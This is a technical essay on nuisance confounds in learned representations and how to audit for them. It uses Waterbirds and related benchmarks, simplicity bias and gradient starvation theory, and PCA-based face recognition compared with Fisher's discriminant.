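# Nuisance confounds in learned representations and how to audit for them

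## What a nuisance confound is and what an audit has to show

A nuisance confound is a property of the data that is irrelevant to a task but correlates with the right answer in the training examples. A model that relies on it can score well while the correlation holds and fail when it breaks. The usual example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds were placed on an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in a forest. A standard image network trained on these pictures classified 97.3% of new pictures correctly when each combination of bird and background was weighted by its share of the training data, but only 60.0% in the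 worst of the four combinations.

The network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, its representation, and a final layer weighs those numbers to produce the answer. The bird is the core feature, which is what the task is about. The background is a nuisance factor because it varies from picture to picture and doesn't affect what kind of bird is there. The direction the bird faces is also a nuisance factor, but it is presumably unrelated to the kind of bird, whereas the background is correlated with the kind of bird in the training pictures. That correlation makes the background a confound as well. The correlation is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold in use, and a decision rule that relies on it is a shortcut. Whether a nuisance factor is also a confound depends on the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land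 and water in their test set, so the background there is still a nuisance factor but no longer a confound.

Whether a factor is a nuisance also depends on the task. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to classify the background instead of the bird, which made the bird the nuisance, and got similar results. Nobody can list a representation's nuisance factors without first saying what the representation is for.

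Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, offer a formal, causal criterion for non-spuriousness. For an input with label y and a representation Z with value z, they measure non-spuriousness by P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y). This is the probability that adding the feature to an input that lacks both the feature and the label would give it the label. For example, adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog would lead an annotator to label it a dog, whereas adding grass would not change the label. As Wang and Jordan point out, the value depends on the population of pictures, so a high value does not guarantee that a classifier will still perform well when the population shifts.

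### Why average accuracy misses it

Researchers have studied this failure under several names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. They complain that each community mostly cites its own work. They also explain that ordinary testing tends to miss the problem because validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so a shortcut keeps producing right answers throughout model selection.

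The arithmetic is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose someone tests a bird classifier on 1,000 pictures with the same 95% match between bird and background as in training:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | 470 of 475 right (99%) | 10 of 25 right (40%) |
| **Landbird** | 20 of 25 right (80%) | 470 of 475 right (99%) |

The classifier gets 970 pictures right, an average accuracy of 97%. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and nuisance factor, is 40%. A rule that classified the birds by background alone would average 95% on these pictures, with 0% in two of the groups.

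Worst-group accuracy is often imprecise because the worst group is usually small. The 40% here comes from only 25 pictures, so its standard error is about ten percentage points. This is why Sagawa and colleagues gave their test set equal numbers of each bird on each background, then weighted the groups by their training proportions when they reported an average.

### Encoded, dominant, used, harmful

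"The model has picked up the background" can mean four different things, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

The weakest claim is that the factor is *encoded*, meaning that someone can recover it from the representation. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, while the network stays fixed. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a probe to predict a land or water background from a bird model's representation. It reached a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, where guessing would give 50%. They also found that training the networks on the birds did not consistently change how well a probe could predict the background. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large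 collection of general photographs, and evidently encoded the background before the bird training began. A successful probe therefore does not show that the bird task put the background into the representation.

A factor is *dominant* if it accounts for much of the variation among representations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measure this by running a regression in the opposite direction from a probe, from the factor to the representation:

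R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²

Here φ(x) is the representation of input x minus the average representation, f(x) is the value of the factor, and W is the linear map that best predicts φ(x) from f(x). The result is the variance explained, the share of the representation's total variation that can be predicted from the factor alone. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions of high variance without using labels. It first finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The analyst has to find out separately what the top directions represent. These directions may also miss some of what the network computes. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to report an easy property and a hard one. It reported both with perfect accuracy, but its first two principal components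 separated the inputs only by the easy property.

Saying that a model *uses* a factor is a causal claim that changing the factor, while leaving the rest of the input alone, changes the output. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the scenery with plain grey. For a network trained on pictures with the 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on ordinary test pictures to 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network trained with a 100% correlation, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The backgrounds were clearly affecting the answers. However, a blank is still an input and may not be neutral. In another of their experiments, the nuisance factor was a handwritten 0 or 1, and they note that a network might well treat an empty space as a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels.

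Finally, the factor is *harmful* if some group or setting gets worse results because of it. Worst-group accuracy measures the worse results but does not by itself show that the factor caused them. Kirichenko and colleagues found a gap between average and worst-group accuracy even on the grey pictures, which had no background left to mislead the model. They attributed the gap to the unequal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds in the training data.

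A representation with two numbers is enough to distinguish the four claims. Suppose the first number is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the second is +3 for a water background and −3 for a land background, and all four combinations are equally common. The variances are 1 and 9, so the background accounts for 90% of the total variance and PCA would rank it first. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the two products, and predicts "waterbird" if the sum is positive.

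With a weight of 1 on the bird and 0 on the background, the background has no effect on the classifier's output, even though it is perfectly encoded and heavily dominant in the representation. With weights of 1 and 0.2, a waterbird scores 1.6 over water and 0.4 over land, so the model uses the background but still gets every answer right. With weights of 1 and 1, the same bird scores 4 over water and −2 over land, and the classifier gets every bird on an unusual background wrong.

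A confound can also do harm without dominating the representation. If the background number were only ±0.1 but had a weight of 20, it would explain about 1% of the variance and still decide every answer. An auditor who looked only at the top principal component would miss it.

The correlation can also distort the measurement of dominance. If 95% of the birds in the toy example sit on their usual background, the background and the bird largely predict each other. With the original values of ±1 and ±3, the formula then gives the background 98% of the variance and the bird 83%, which add up to well over 100%. Lampinen and colleagues avoid this by making their features statistically independent. An auditor who wants to know how dominant a confound is should likewise measure it on balanced data.

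### The bird network with a new last layer

Real networks have far longer representations, but Kirichenko and colleagues report that the bird classifier's score for a picture is close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. Their main experiment relies on this separation. They took a network trained in the ordinary way on the correlated pictures, discarded its last layer and froze the rest. They then fitted a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out pictures, with equal numbers from each of the four groups and a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The fall is expected, because the average weights the groups by their training proportions, which make the background a good clue.

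Retraining only the last layer leaves the representation of every picture unchanged, so a probe would recover the background equally well before and after. The experiment does not measure the background's dominance, meaning its share of the variance in this network, but that share does not change either. Only the last layer's weights change, and this removes most of the harm. Encoding and dominance therefore cannot determine whether a model performs badly on some group. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also attributes the gain from retraining the last layer to its weights, which drop sharply on the neurons that carry the spurious feature relative to those that carry the core feature. Retraining more of the network may or may not suppress the spurious feature, according to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024).

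Izmailov and colleagues found much the same for training methods that target the worst group from the start. One of these, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average loss. On the birds it reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy, against 68.8% for ordinary training. When both networks got a new last layer, it reached 90% and ordinary training reached 91.1%, so its original advantage came mostly from better last-layer weights rather than a better representation of birds.

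These results, including the 92.9%, are compatible with the repaired classifier still making some use of the background. The repair also works only if the representation already contains the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training example, a new last layer could no longer recover the vehicle with high accuracy.

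### The three standard test sets

The bird pictures are known as Waterbirds, and most work on spurious correlations reports results on them and two other datasets. Waterbirds is small, with 4,795 training pictures, of which 56 show a waterbird on land. Because its makers control the pasting, they can balance the test pictures, which is not possible with the other two datasets. Waterbirds may be too easy for some purposes. Izmailov and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds, fitted only the last layer on balanced bird pictures, and got 88.2% worst-group accuracy. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main yardstick for how well a method learns features.

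CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. The nuisance factor is gender, since 94% of the people labeled "blond" are women. Sagawa and colleagues count 162,770 training pictures, of which 1,387 show blond men. Izmailov and colleagues found that for many networks gender became harder to predict from the representation as training went on, which they did not see with the bird backgrounds.

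MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In this crowdsourced data, contradictions contain the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" unusually often, so the nuisance factor is whether the second sentence contains one of these words. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of negation gives six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

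All three sets remain in use. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) test on them in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, but caution that negation words in the third, MultiNLI, may be neither simple nor dispensable, because a reader sometimes needs them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If so, negation is part nuisance and part core feature, and a model that responded to it less would not necessarily be better.

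## How training gives some factors more of the representation than others

In a photograph, the background differs from the bird in size, in how hard it is to recognise and in how closely it follows the label. Studying a network trained on bird photographs therefore cannot show which of these differences gives a factor a large share of the representation. Lampinen and colleagues separated the differences by using artificial inputs, each a string of a few dozen random bits. They trained a small network to compute two independent properties of the string, each through its own output. The easy property is the value of one bit, which appeared in four places in most runs. The hard property is the parity of four other bits (whether the number of ones among them is odd). The remaining bits are noise.

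The network learned to report both properties perfectly. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up addressed to neuroscientists, reports that the easy property explains over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer, the last before the outputs, and the hard property only around 5%. The task doesn't require this imbalance, since each output needs just one yes-or-no answer from that layer.

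For a yes-or-no property, the formula for variance explained takes a simple form. The best linear prediction of a representation is the average representation of all inputs with the same answer. If p is the share of inputs that have the property, and Δ is the difference between the two averages, then

R² = p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²

R² is the variance due to the distance between the two averages, divided by the total variance of the representation. Both properties hold for half the strings, so a tenfold difference in the variance they explain means that Δ is about three times as long for the easy property as for the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues fitted the regression on one set of strings and measured R² on another, which keeps chance patterns from inflating the result.

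These directions also affected the output. Adding or subtracting enough of the easy property's Δ flipped the network's easy answer on every string without changing its hard answers. The hard property's Δ did the same for the hard answers, and much smaller changes were enough.

### Why the easy property takes up more

Part of the explanation is that the network learns the easy property first. A linear probe can read it with at least 98% accuracy from the penultimate layer of an untrained network. To remove this head start, Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on parity alone until it converged, then added the easy property. The gap narrowed, but the easy property still ended up with more of the variance. In the ordinary runs, for reasons the study did not establish, the easy property's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was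 getting better at parity.

Another part is that a network can represent a nonlinear property in several ways that are not equivalent. The smallest case is XOR, the parity of two bits. Here are two hand-built designs, each with two hidden units:

| Input bits | XOR | Design A: "at least one is 1", "not both are 1" | Design B: "only the first is 1", "only the second is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
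| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The next layer can compute XOR from either design by adding the two numbers, then subtracting 1 in design A. Design A gives the inputs 0,1 and 1,0 the same representation, while design B separates them and gives 0,0 and 1,1 the same representation. Each design loses information that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn one into the other. By the formula above, XOR explains only a third of the variance in either design, even though both compute nothing else. The other two thirds come from differences between inputs with the same XOR value.

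To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues reran the regression with all sixteen patterns of the four parity bits as predictors, which captures any representation of those bits. The gap stayed large when the network had learned both properties together. When it had learned parity first, the gap vanished or, in some cases, reversed slightly in favor of the hard property. So learning order and the variety of possible representations together account for the gap in these networks. An auditor could rarely repeat this analysis on a real model, because it requires knowing in advance which parts of the input the hard property depends on.

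How common a property is also affects how much of the representation's variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard properties. One easy and one hard property were each present in 50% of the examples, and the other two in only 10%. The rarer ones explained less variance, though the network output all four perfectly. They suggest that the network learns common properties earlier because those properties get more training updates. However, some of the difference is arithmetic. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a property present in half the examples and 0.09 for one present in a tenth, so the rare property would explain about a third as much variance even if Δ were equally long.

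Finally, the form of the output affects how much of the representation each factor gets. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read a string of letters and report eight properties of it one after another. Properties reported earlier tended to explain more of the variance in the representation just before the output, regardless of which properties they were. In a similar experiment with English sentences, properties with many possible answers, such as which noun is the subject, explained more of the variance than properties with two, such as whether that noun is singular.

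All these networks were trained on every property that was measured, whereas a bird classifier isn't trained to report the background. The results therefore don't directly show how much variance an unwanted factor will take up. One network that Lampinen and colleagues examined unit by unit gives a hint. Many of its units also carried some signal about other inputs, and training amplified that signal along with the rest.

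### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

A harder property sometimes explains more of the variance in a representation than an easier one. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape. In plain convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance, as expected, since a single pixel is enough to determine it. In ResNets, which add connections that carry a layer's input past the layer, shape explained the most, although these networks also learned colour first and shape last. When the pictures contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, colour and texture explained more of the variance than shape in ResNets too, but the differences had nearly disappeared by the penultimate layer.

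The training method can also reverse the pattern. When the small bit-string networks were trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, they devoted slightly more variance to the hard property, but only once training had fully converged. Transformers trained on letter strings showed no such reversal. In transformers that read strings of nested brackets, the factor that explained the most variance depended on the layer. It was the depth of nesting at the end of the half that reads the input, and the type of the first bracket just before the output. The gap between the easy and hard properties was larger in deep bit-string networks than in shallow ones. Because a factor's simplicity is only a rough guide to its share of the variance, an auditor has to measure that share in the model and layer being audited.

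### When both features predict the same label

Lampinen and colleagues gave each property its own output, so the network had to learn both. But a confound and a core feature predict the same label, so the network may never need the core feature.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which features a network relies on when each one is enough for perfect accuracy. Their inputs had 50 coordinates. In one coordinate, a single threshold separates the two classes. In each of the others, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. After training, they replaced a coordinate's values with values drawn at random from the data, which broke its link to the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they did this to the simple coordinate, but did not change when they did it to all the others at once. The same kinds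 of network reached 100% accuracy when the simple coordinate was absent, so they could learn the complex ones.

This tendency is called simplicity bias, and it can lower accuracy even when the data don't change between training and testing. In another dataset, a classifier could reach at most 95% accuracy using only the simple coordinate, but 100% using any one of the complex coordinates. The networks relied on the simple one and got about 95% on new examples. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had evidently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a complex feature. A careful search over learning rates and other settings did not fix this.

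The definition of simplicity is less settled. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several, including how few parameters a model needs to learn a feature and how well a probe can read it before training. Paren argues that these definitions probably agree in most practical cases, but uses a more direct distinction between predictivity and availability. A feature's predictivity is how often it matches the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. A shortcut can be more available than another feature but less predictive, as it was in the experiment with the 95% coordinate.

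Architecture also matters. On noisy parity tasks, Paren found that transformers handled noise better than multilayer perceptrons, the plain networks used in the bit-string experiments, but were worse at learning complex features, even highly predictive ones. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation, so these differences may not be due to architecture alone.

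### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is one explanation of how simplicity bias arises. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended it to features that differ in strength.

The mechanism follows from cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification. With two classes, an example's loss is log(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is positive when the network gives the right answer and grows with its confidence in that answer. The example's gradient with respect to the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). At the start of training m is about 0, so this factor is about 0.5 for every example.

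Suppose a bird network has learned only the background, which gives a margin of 3 on the 95% of pictures with the usual background and −3 on the other 5%. The pull of each usual picture has dropped to 0.047, and the pull of each unusual one has risen to 0.953. Weighted by their shares, the two groups contribute 0.045 and 0.048. The background's weight roughly stops growing because the groups push it in opposite directions. Both groups push the bird's weight in the same direction, so the network keeps learning about the bird, but more slowly, because the total pull is only 0.093, less than a fifth of what it was at the start. Without any unusual pictures, the background's weight would keep growing and the pull toward the bird would fade to almost nothing.

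*Gradient Starvation* defines feature i as starving feature j if dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0, where s_i is the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* is the trained network's response to feature j. This means that making feature i stronger causes the trained network to use feature j less. The paper proves that this happens whenever two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples. The proof covers two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. Its "features" are mathematical directions in that linear approximation and need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as a background.

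In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved bands of points. Shifting the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, made the network rely on horizontal position and ignore vertical position. Longer training, dropout and a penalty on large weights did not change this. Penalising large outputs did, because it limited the network's response to the dominant feature and allowed its response to the other to grow.

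### A theorem for XOR with a shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a similar result for a network without the linear approximation. Each input has d entries, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same, so the core feature is the XOR of those two entries. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, called the minority group. The remaining entries are noise.

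The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps, using a fresh batch of examples for each. The theorem assumes small initial weights, a small learning rate η, enough hidden units and large batches. It also assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share of the data approaches zero as d grows. Under these conditions, after about log(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer for some initial weights, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^−C on the majority and at most d^−C on the minority, where C is a large constant. This holds with probability at least 1 − d^−C. For large d, the network is then right on nearly all of the majority and wrong on nearly all of the minority. The same amount of training would have been enough to learn XOR if the shortcut had been absent.

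The network learns the shortcut faster because the third entry predicts the label by itself, while neither of the first two does. Early in training, the weights for both features grow geometrically, but those for XOR get a boost smaller by a factor of about √d. Once the shortcut gives the majority examples large margins, their contribution to the gradient drops exponentially, as in gradient starvation, and the minority is too small to make up for the loss.

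The theorem covers only a limited length of training, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR eventually. It also leaves out the more realistic case in which λ stays fixed as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar study that case with simulations and a calculation for a single idealised neuron. In the calculation, the shortcut settles at a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.9 for λ = 5% (close to the balance in the bird example). XOR then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.28 for a minority of 5% and 0.014 for a minority of 0.1%, so learning the core feature takes roughly twenty times as long with the smaller minority.

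In simulations with 100 entries and a minority of 10%, the shortcut continued to dominate. With a large enough minority, several of the ten neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that this split explains why retraining the last layer works. Their explanation would fit the failure that Kirichenko and colleagues saw when a digit always matched the vehicle label, since such a dataset has no minority.

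### Why variance is not importance

In the toy representation with ±1 for the bird and ±3 for the background, the background accounted for 90% of the variance whether or not the final layer used it. Its share can also change while the classifier's behaviour stays the same. Multiplying the bird's number by 10 and dividing its weight in the final layer by 10 leaves every score unchanged, but the variances become 100 and 9, so the background's share drops to about 8%.

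If a layer produces the representation h and the next layer multiplies it by the weights W, one can replace h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A without changing the output, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. Infinitely many networks therefore behave identically on every input but differ in which factor accounts for the most variance in the representation. This means one cannot tell from variance shares alone which factors affect the network's answers, or by how much.

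One objection is that training does not choose A at random. Lampinen and colleagues raise it against their own word "bias" in their follow-up, arguing that the differences in variance reflect real differences in how the network computes the two properties and have real effects. In the interventions described above, for example, smaller changes to the representation were enough to flip the hard answers. Lampinen and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the bit-string representations to predict a label that both properties predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both properties equally when both were weak predictors but leaned toward the easy one when both were strong, consistent with the general tendency of linear classifiers to favour high-variance directions.

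The reply is right about these effects, but they concern what happens when someone disturbs the representation or builds on it. Rescaling changes them too. In the toy example, it raises the change needed to flip the bird's number from 2 to 20, although the model's answers to pictures stay the same. An auditor can reasonably use variance to judge what a new classifier might pick up from a representation, but not what the existing model uses.

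Variance can also mislead comparisons between models. Lampinen and colleagues found that, by a standard measure of similarity between representations, a network trained on both properties is very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very dissimilar to one trained only on the hard one. Ignoring variance and treating all directions as equally important would not solve the problem, because most of the weight would go to directions that have no effect on the network's answers. The bit-string network has 64 units in its penultimate layer but only two outputs, so at most two independent directions can affect its answers and at least 62 cannot.

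## How PCA can bury the feature of interest under lighting

PCA ranks directions by variance, so a large nuisance factor ranks above a small core feature. People often start by using PCA to shorten a representation, keeping the top few components and discarding the rest as noise, which no later step can recover. The classic example is face recognition in the 1990s, where the core feature was the person's identity and the largest nuisance factor was often the lighting.

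### PCA as an eigenvalue problem

Let x be a representation after subtracting the average, which for a photograph can simply be the list of its pixel values. The covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. For a direction w of length 1, the score of x along w is wᵀx, and the variance of that score is

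E[(wᵀx)²] = wᵀΣw

The first principal component is the w that makes this variance as large as possible. To keep the length fixed at 1, one adds a multiplier λ and sets the derivative of wᵀΣw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero, which gives

Σw = λw

So w has to be an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that multiplication by Σ stretches or shrinks but does not turn. The variance along w is its eigenvalue λ. The first component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second is the one with the next largest, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so each component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by their sum.

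The only input to this calculation is Σ, so the result does not depend on the task. Two datasets with the same covariance matrix have the same principal components, even if one is for recognising people and the other for recognising lamps. PCA is optimal for reconstruction. For any k, reconstructing the data from the top k components gives the smallest average squared error possible with k directions. An error of a given size counts the same whether it is in a shadow or in the shape of a nose.

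### A worked example with two factors

Suppose a representation has two independent numbers, one for identity with variance 1 and one for lighting with variance 25. The covariance matrix then has 1 and 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvectors are the two axes. Lighting accounts for 25/26 of the variance, or 96%. A common rule of thumb is to keep enough components to explain 95% of the variance, which here keeps only lighting and discards identity. Dropping the top component instead would preserve identity perfectly.

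Now suppose that some people mostly had their pictures taken in a brighter room, so that identity and lighting correlate at 0.6. The standard deviations are 1 and 5, which makes the covariance 0.6 × 1 × 5 = 3. The eigenvalues solve λ² − 26λ + 16 = 0, which gives 25.37 and 0.63. The top component is no longer pure lighting. It tilts about 7 degrees toward identity, and the remaining score is

0.99 × identity − 0.12 × lighting

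This score correlates with identity at only about 0.79. The small tilt has a large effect because lighting varies so much. The term 0.12 × lighting has a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 1 for identity. The remaining score explains 62% of the variance in identity, and the other 38% was removed with the top component. Lighting alone explains 36% (the square of its 0.6 correlation with identity), so the loss is almost exactly the part of identity that lighting predicts. The method did remove lighting well, since the remaining score correlates with it at only −0.02.

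Dropping the top component works less well when lighting varies less. If both factors had variance 1 and still correlated at 0.6, the top component would lie halfway between them, and the remaining score would correlate with identity at only 0.45. Dropping the top component is safest when the nuisance factor varies much more than the core feature and is uncorrelated with it. In all these cases, someone who kept both scores could still recover identity exactly.

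### Eigenfaces and the first-three rule

In 1987 Sirovich and Kirby used PCA to compress pictures of faces. On 115 pictures of white men, about 40 components were enough to reproduce the cropped faces with pixel errors of around 2%. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, adapted this method to recognise people. They computed the principal components of a set of training faces and described each new face by its scores on the top few. They then matched it to the known person whose average scores were closest. Each component is a list of pixel values that looks like a ghostly face when displayed as a picture, hence the name "eigenface".

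A picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 coordinates, so Σ has 16,384 rows and columns, and computing its eigenvectors directly is slow. But 16 training pictures can vary around their average in at most 15 directions. If the columns of a matrix A are the training pictures minus their average, Σ is proportional to AAᵀ. Turk and Pentland found the eigenvectors v of AᵀA, which has only 16 rows and columns. Multiplying both sides of AᵀAv = μv by A gives AAᵀ(Av) = μ(Av), so each nonzero Av is an eigenvector of AAᵀ and therefore of Σ.

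Turk and Pentland tested the method on more than 2,500 pictures of 16 people, taken under three lighting conditions, at three head sizes and at three head orientations. With seven eigenfaces, it identified 96% of pictures correctly on average when the lighting changed, 85% when the orientation changed and 64% when the size changed. This test could not show lighting taking up a component, because each training set contained one picture of each person, all taken under the same lighting. The procedure they recommend uses several pictures of each person with some variation in expression and lighting, which puts lighting into the covariance matrix.

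They also admit that the background significantly affected how their system classified the faces, because PCA treats all pixels alike. To reduce this effect, they faded out the edges of each picture.

Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, explain that when lighting varies across the training images, the eigenfaces preserve that variation, and pictures of different people can end up mixed together. They cite an earlier finding that changes in lighting and viewing direction almost always alter a picture of a face more than a change of person does. One popular remedy was to discard the first three eigenfaces. Martínez and Kak (2001), in *PCA versus LDA*, credit Pentland and colleagues with showing that this improved recognition, and cite a later result that discarding more than three generally made it worse.

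### Why three

The number comes from the physics of matte surfaces. When a distant light shines on such a surface, the brightness at a point p is

E(p) = a(p) n(p)ᵀs

Here a(p) is the share of light that the surface reflects at p, n(p) is a unit vector perpendicular to the surface, and s is the direction of the light multiplied by its intensity. Only s, a vector of three numbers, depends on the light. For a whole picture, x = Bs, where B has one row for each pixel and three columns. Every picture of the face from the same viewpoint is therefore a weighted sum of the same three columns, so three pictures taken under suitably different lights are enough to construct the picture under any other light.

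Real faces fit this only roughly. Where the surface faces away from the light, the formula gives a negative brightness, but the actual pixel is black. Shiny skin and changes in expression also cause deviations from the formula.

The formula also gives three dimensions for each face, and not three for a whole collection. Five people could need fifteen. Discarding three components for everyone can work only because faces have similar shapes. If B̄ is the average of everyone's matrices and Bₖ is the matrix for person k, then

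x = B̄s + (Bₖ − B̄)s

The term B̄s is the same for everyone under a given light and stays within three dimensions. It is likely to be large, so it will tend to fill the top three components. The other term contains the person's identity, but it need not be orthogonal to the lighting dimensions. For example, someone whose skin reflects 20% less light than the average face at every point has Bₖ = 0.8B̄. That person differs from the average only within the three shared dimensions, so discarding those dimensions removes the difference.

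### Fisher's linear discriminant

If the training pictures are labeled with people's names, one can measure directly which variation separates people and which occurs among pictures of the same person. Fisher's linear discriminant, which Ronald Fisher developed in 1936 for classifying species, does this with two matrices. For c people, let μ be the average of all the pictures, μᵢ the average of person i's pictures and Nᵢ their number. Then

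S_B = Σᵢ Nᵢ(μᵢ − μ)(μᵢ − μ)ᵀ

S_W = Σᵢ Σₓ (x − μᵢ)(x − μᵢ)ᵀ

where Σ now means a sum, and the inner sum runs over the pictures of person i. S_B is the between-class scatter, which measures how far apart the people's averages are. S_W is the within-class scatter, which measures how much pictures of the same person differ. The two add up to the total scatter, which is the covariance matrix times the number of pictures. PCA maximises wᵀ(S_B + S_W)w, so a direction scores equally well for either kind of variation. Fisher's method maximises the ratio

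wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w

The directions with the highest ratio of between-class scatter to within-class scatter solve S_B w = λS_W w, where S_B and S_W are the between-class and within-class scatter matrices. With c classes, at most c − 1 of these directions have a ratio above zero. If lighting is independent of identity, it has large within-class scatter and almost no between-class scatter, so its ratio is close to zero however large its variance is. Multiplying every lighting value by 10 would multiply both scatters by 100, which would leave the ratio unchanged but would move lighting further up PCA's ranking.

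Photographs have far more pixels than there are training pictures, so the within-class scatter is exactly zero in many directions, which makes Fisher's ratio useless. In their "Fisherfaces" method, Belhumeur and colleagues therefore first used PCA to reduce the N training pictures of c people to N − c dimensions, and then applied Fisher's method. The PCA step discards only the c − 1 components with the least variance, so the high-variance lighting components cannot displace the ones that carry identity.

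### The Harvard and Yale experiments

Belhumeur and colleagues compared Fisherfaces with three other methods. Correlation matches a new picture to the most similar training picture, pixel by pixel. Eigenfaces does the same with PCA scores instead of pixels. The Linear Subspace method uses the physics above to fit a three-dimensional subspace to each person's pictures, then picks the person whose subspace is nearest to the new picture.

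Their first test used 330 pictures of five people from a Harvard collection that varied the direction of the light in steps of 15 degrees. They trained each method on pictures with the light within 15 degrees of the camera and tested it with the light further to the side. All of the methods made no errors when the test lighting was also nearly frontal. They then trained on both the nearly frontal pictures and those lit from 75 degrees, and tested on the angles in between. The error rates, in percent, were:

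| Method | Frontal training, 30° | Frontal training, 45° | Frontal and 75° training, 30° | Frontal and 75° training, 45° | Frontal and 75° training, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eigenfaces, components 1–4** | 31.1 | 47.7 | 53.3 | 75.4 | 52.9 |
| **Eigenfaces, components 4–7** | 13.3 | 41.5 | 31.1 | 60.0 | 29.4 |
| **Eigenfaces, components 1–10** | 4.4 | 41.5 | 11.1 | 33.9 | 20.0 |
| **Eigenfaces, components 4–13** | 4.4 | 27.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
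| **Correlation** | 0.0 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| **Linear Subspace** | 4.4 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| **Fisherfaces** | 0.0 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

For a given number of components, leaving out the first three never increased the error and usually reduced it. But components 4–13 also include three later components that 1–10 do not, and these could explain some of the improvement. Correlation helps to separate the two effects because it is equivalent to Eigenfaces with every component kept. After frontal training, correlation gave 33.9% errors at 45 degrees and components 4–13 gave 27.7%, so the improvement did not come just from the added components. After training on both kinds of lighting, however, correlation was better than components 4–13 at 30 and 60 degrees, apparently because using so few components did more harm than keeping the lighting variation.

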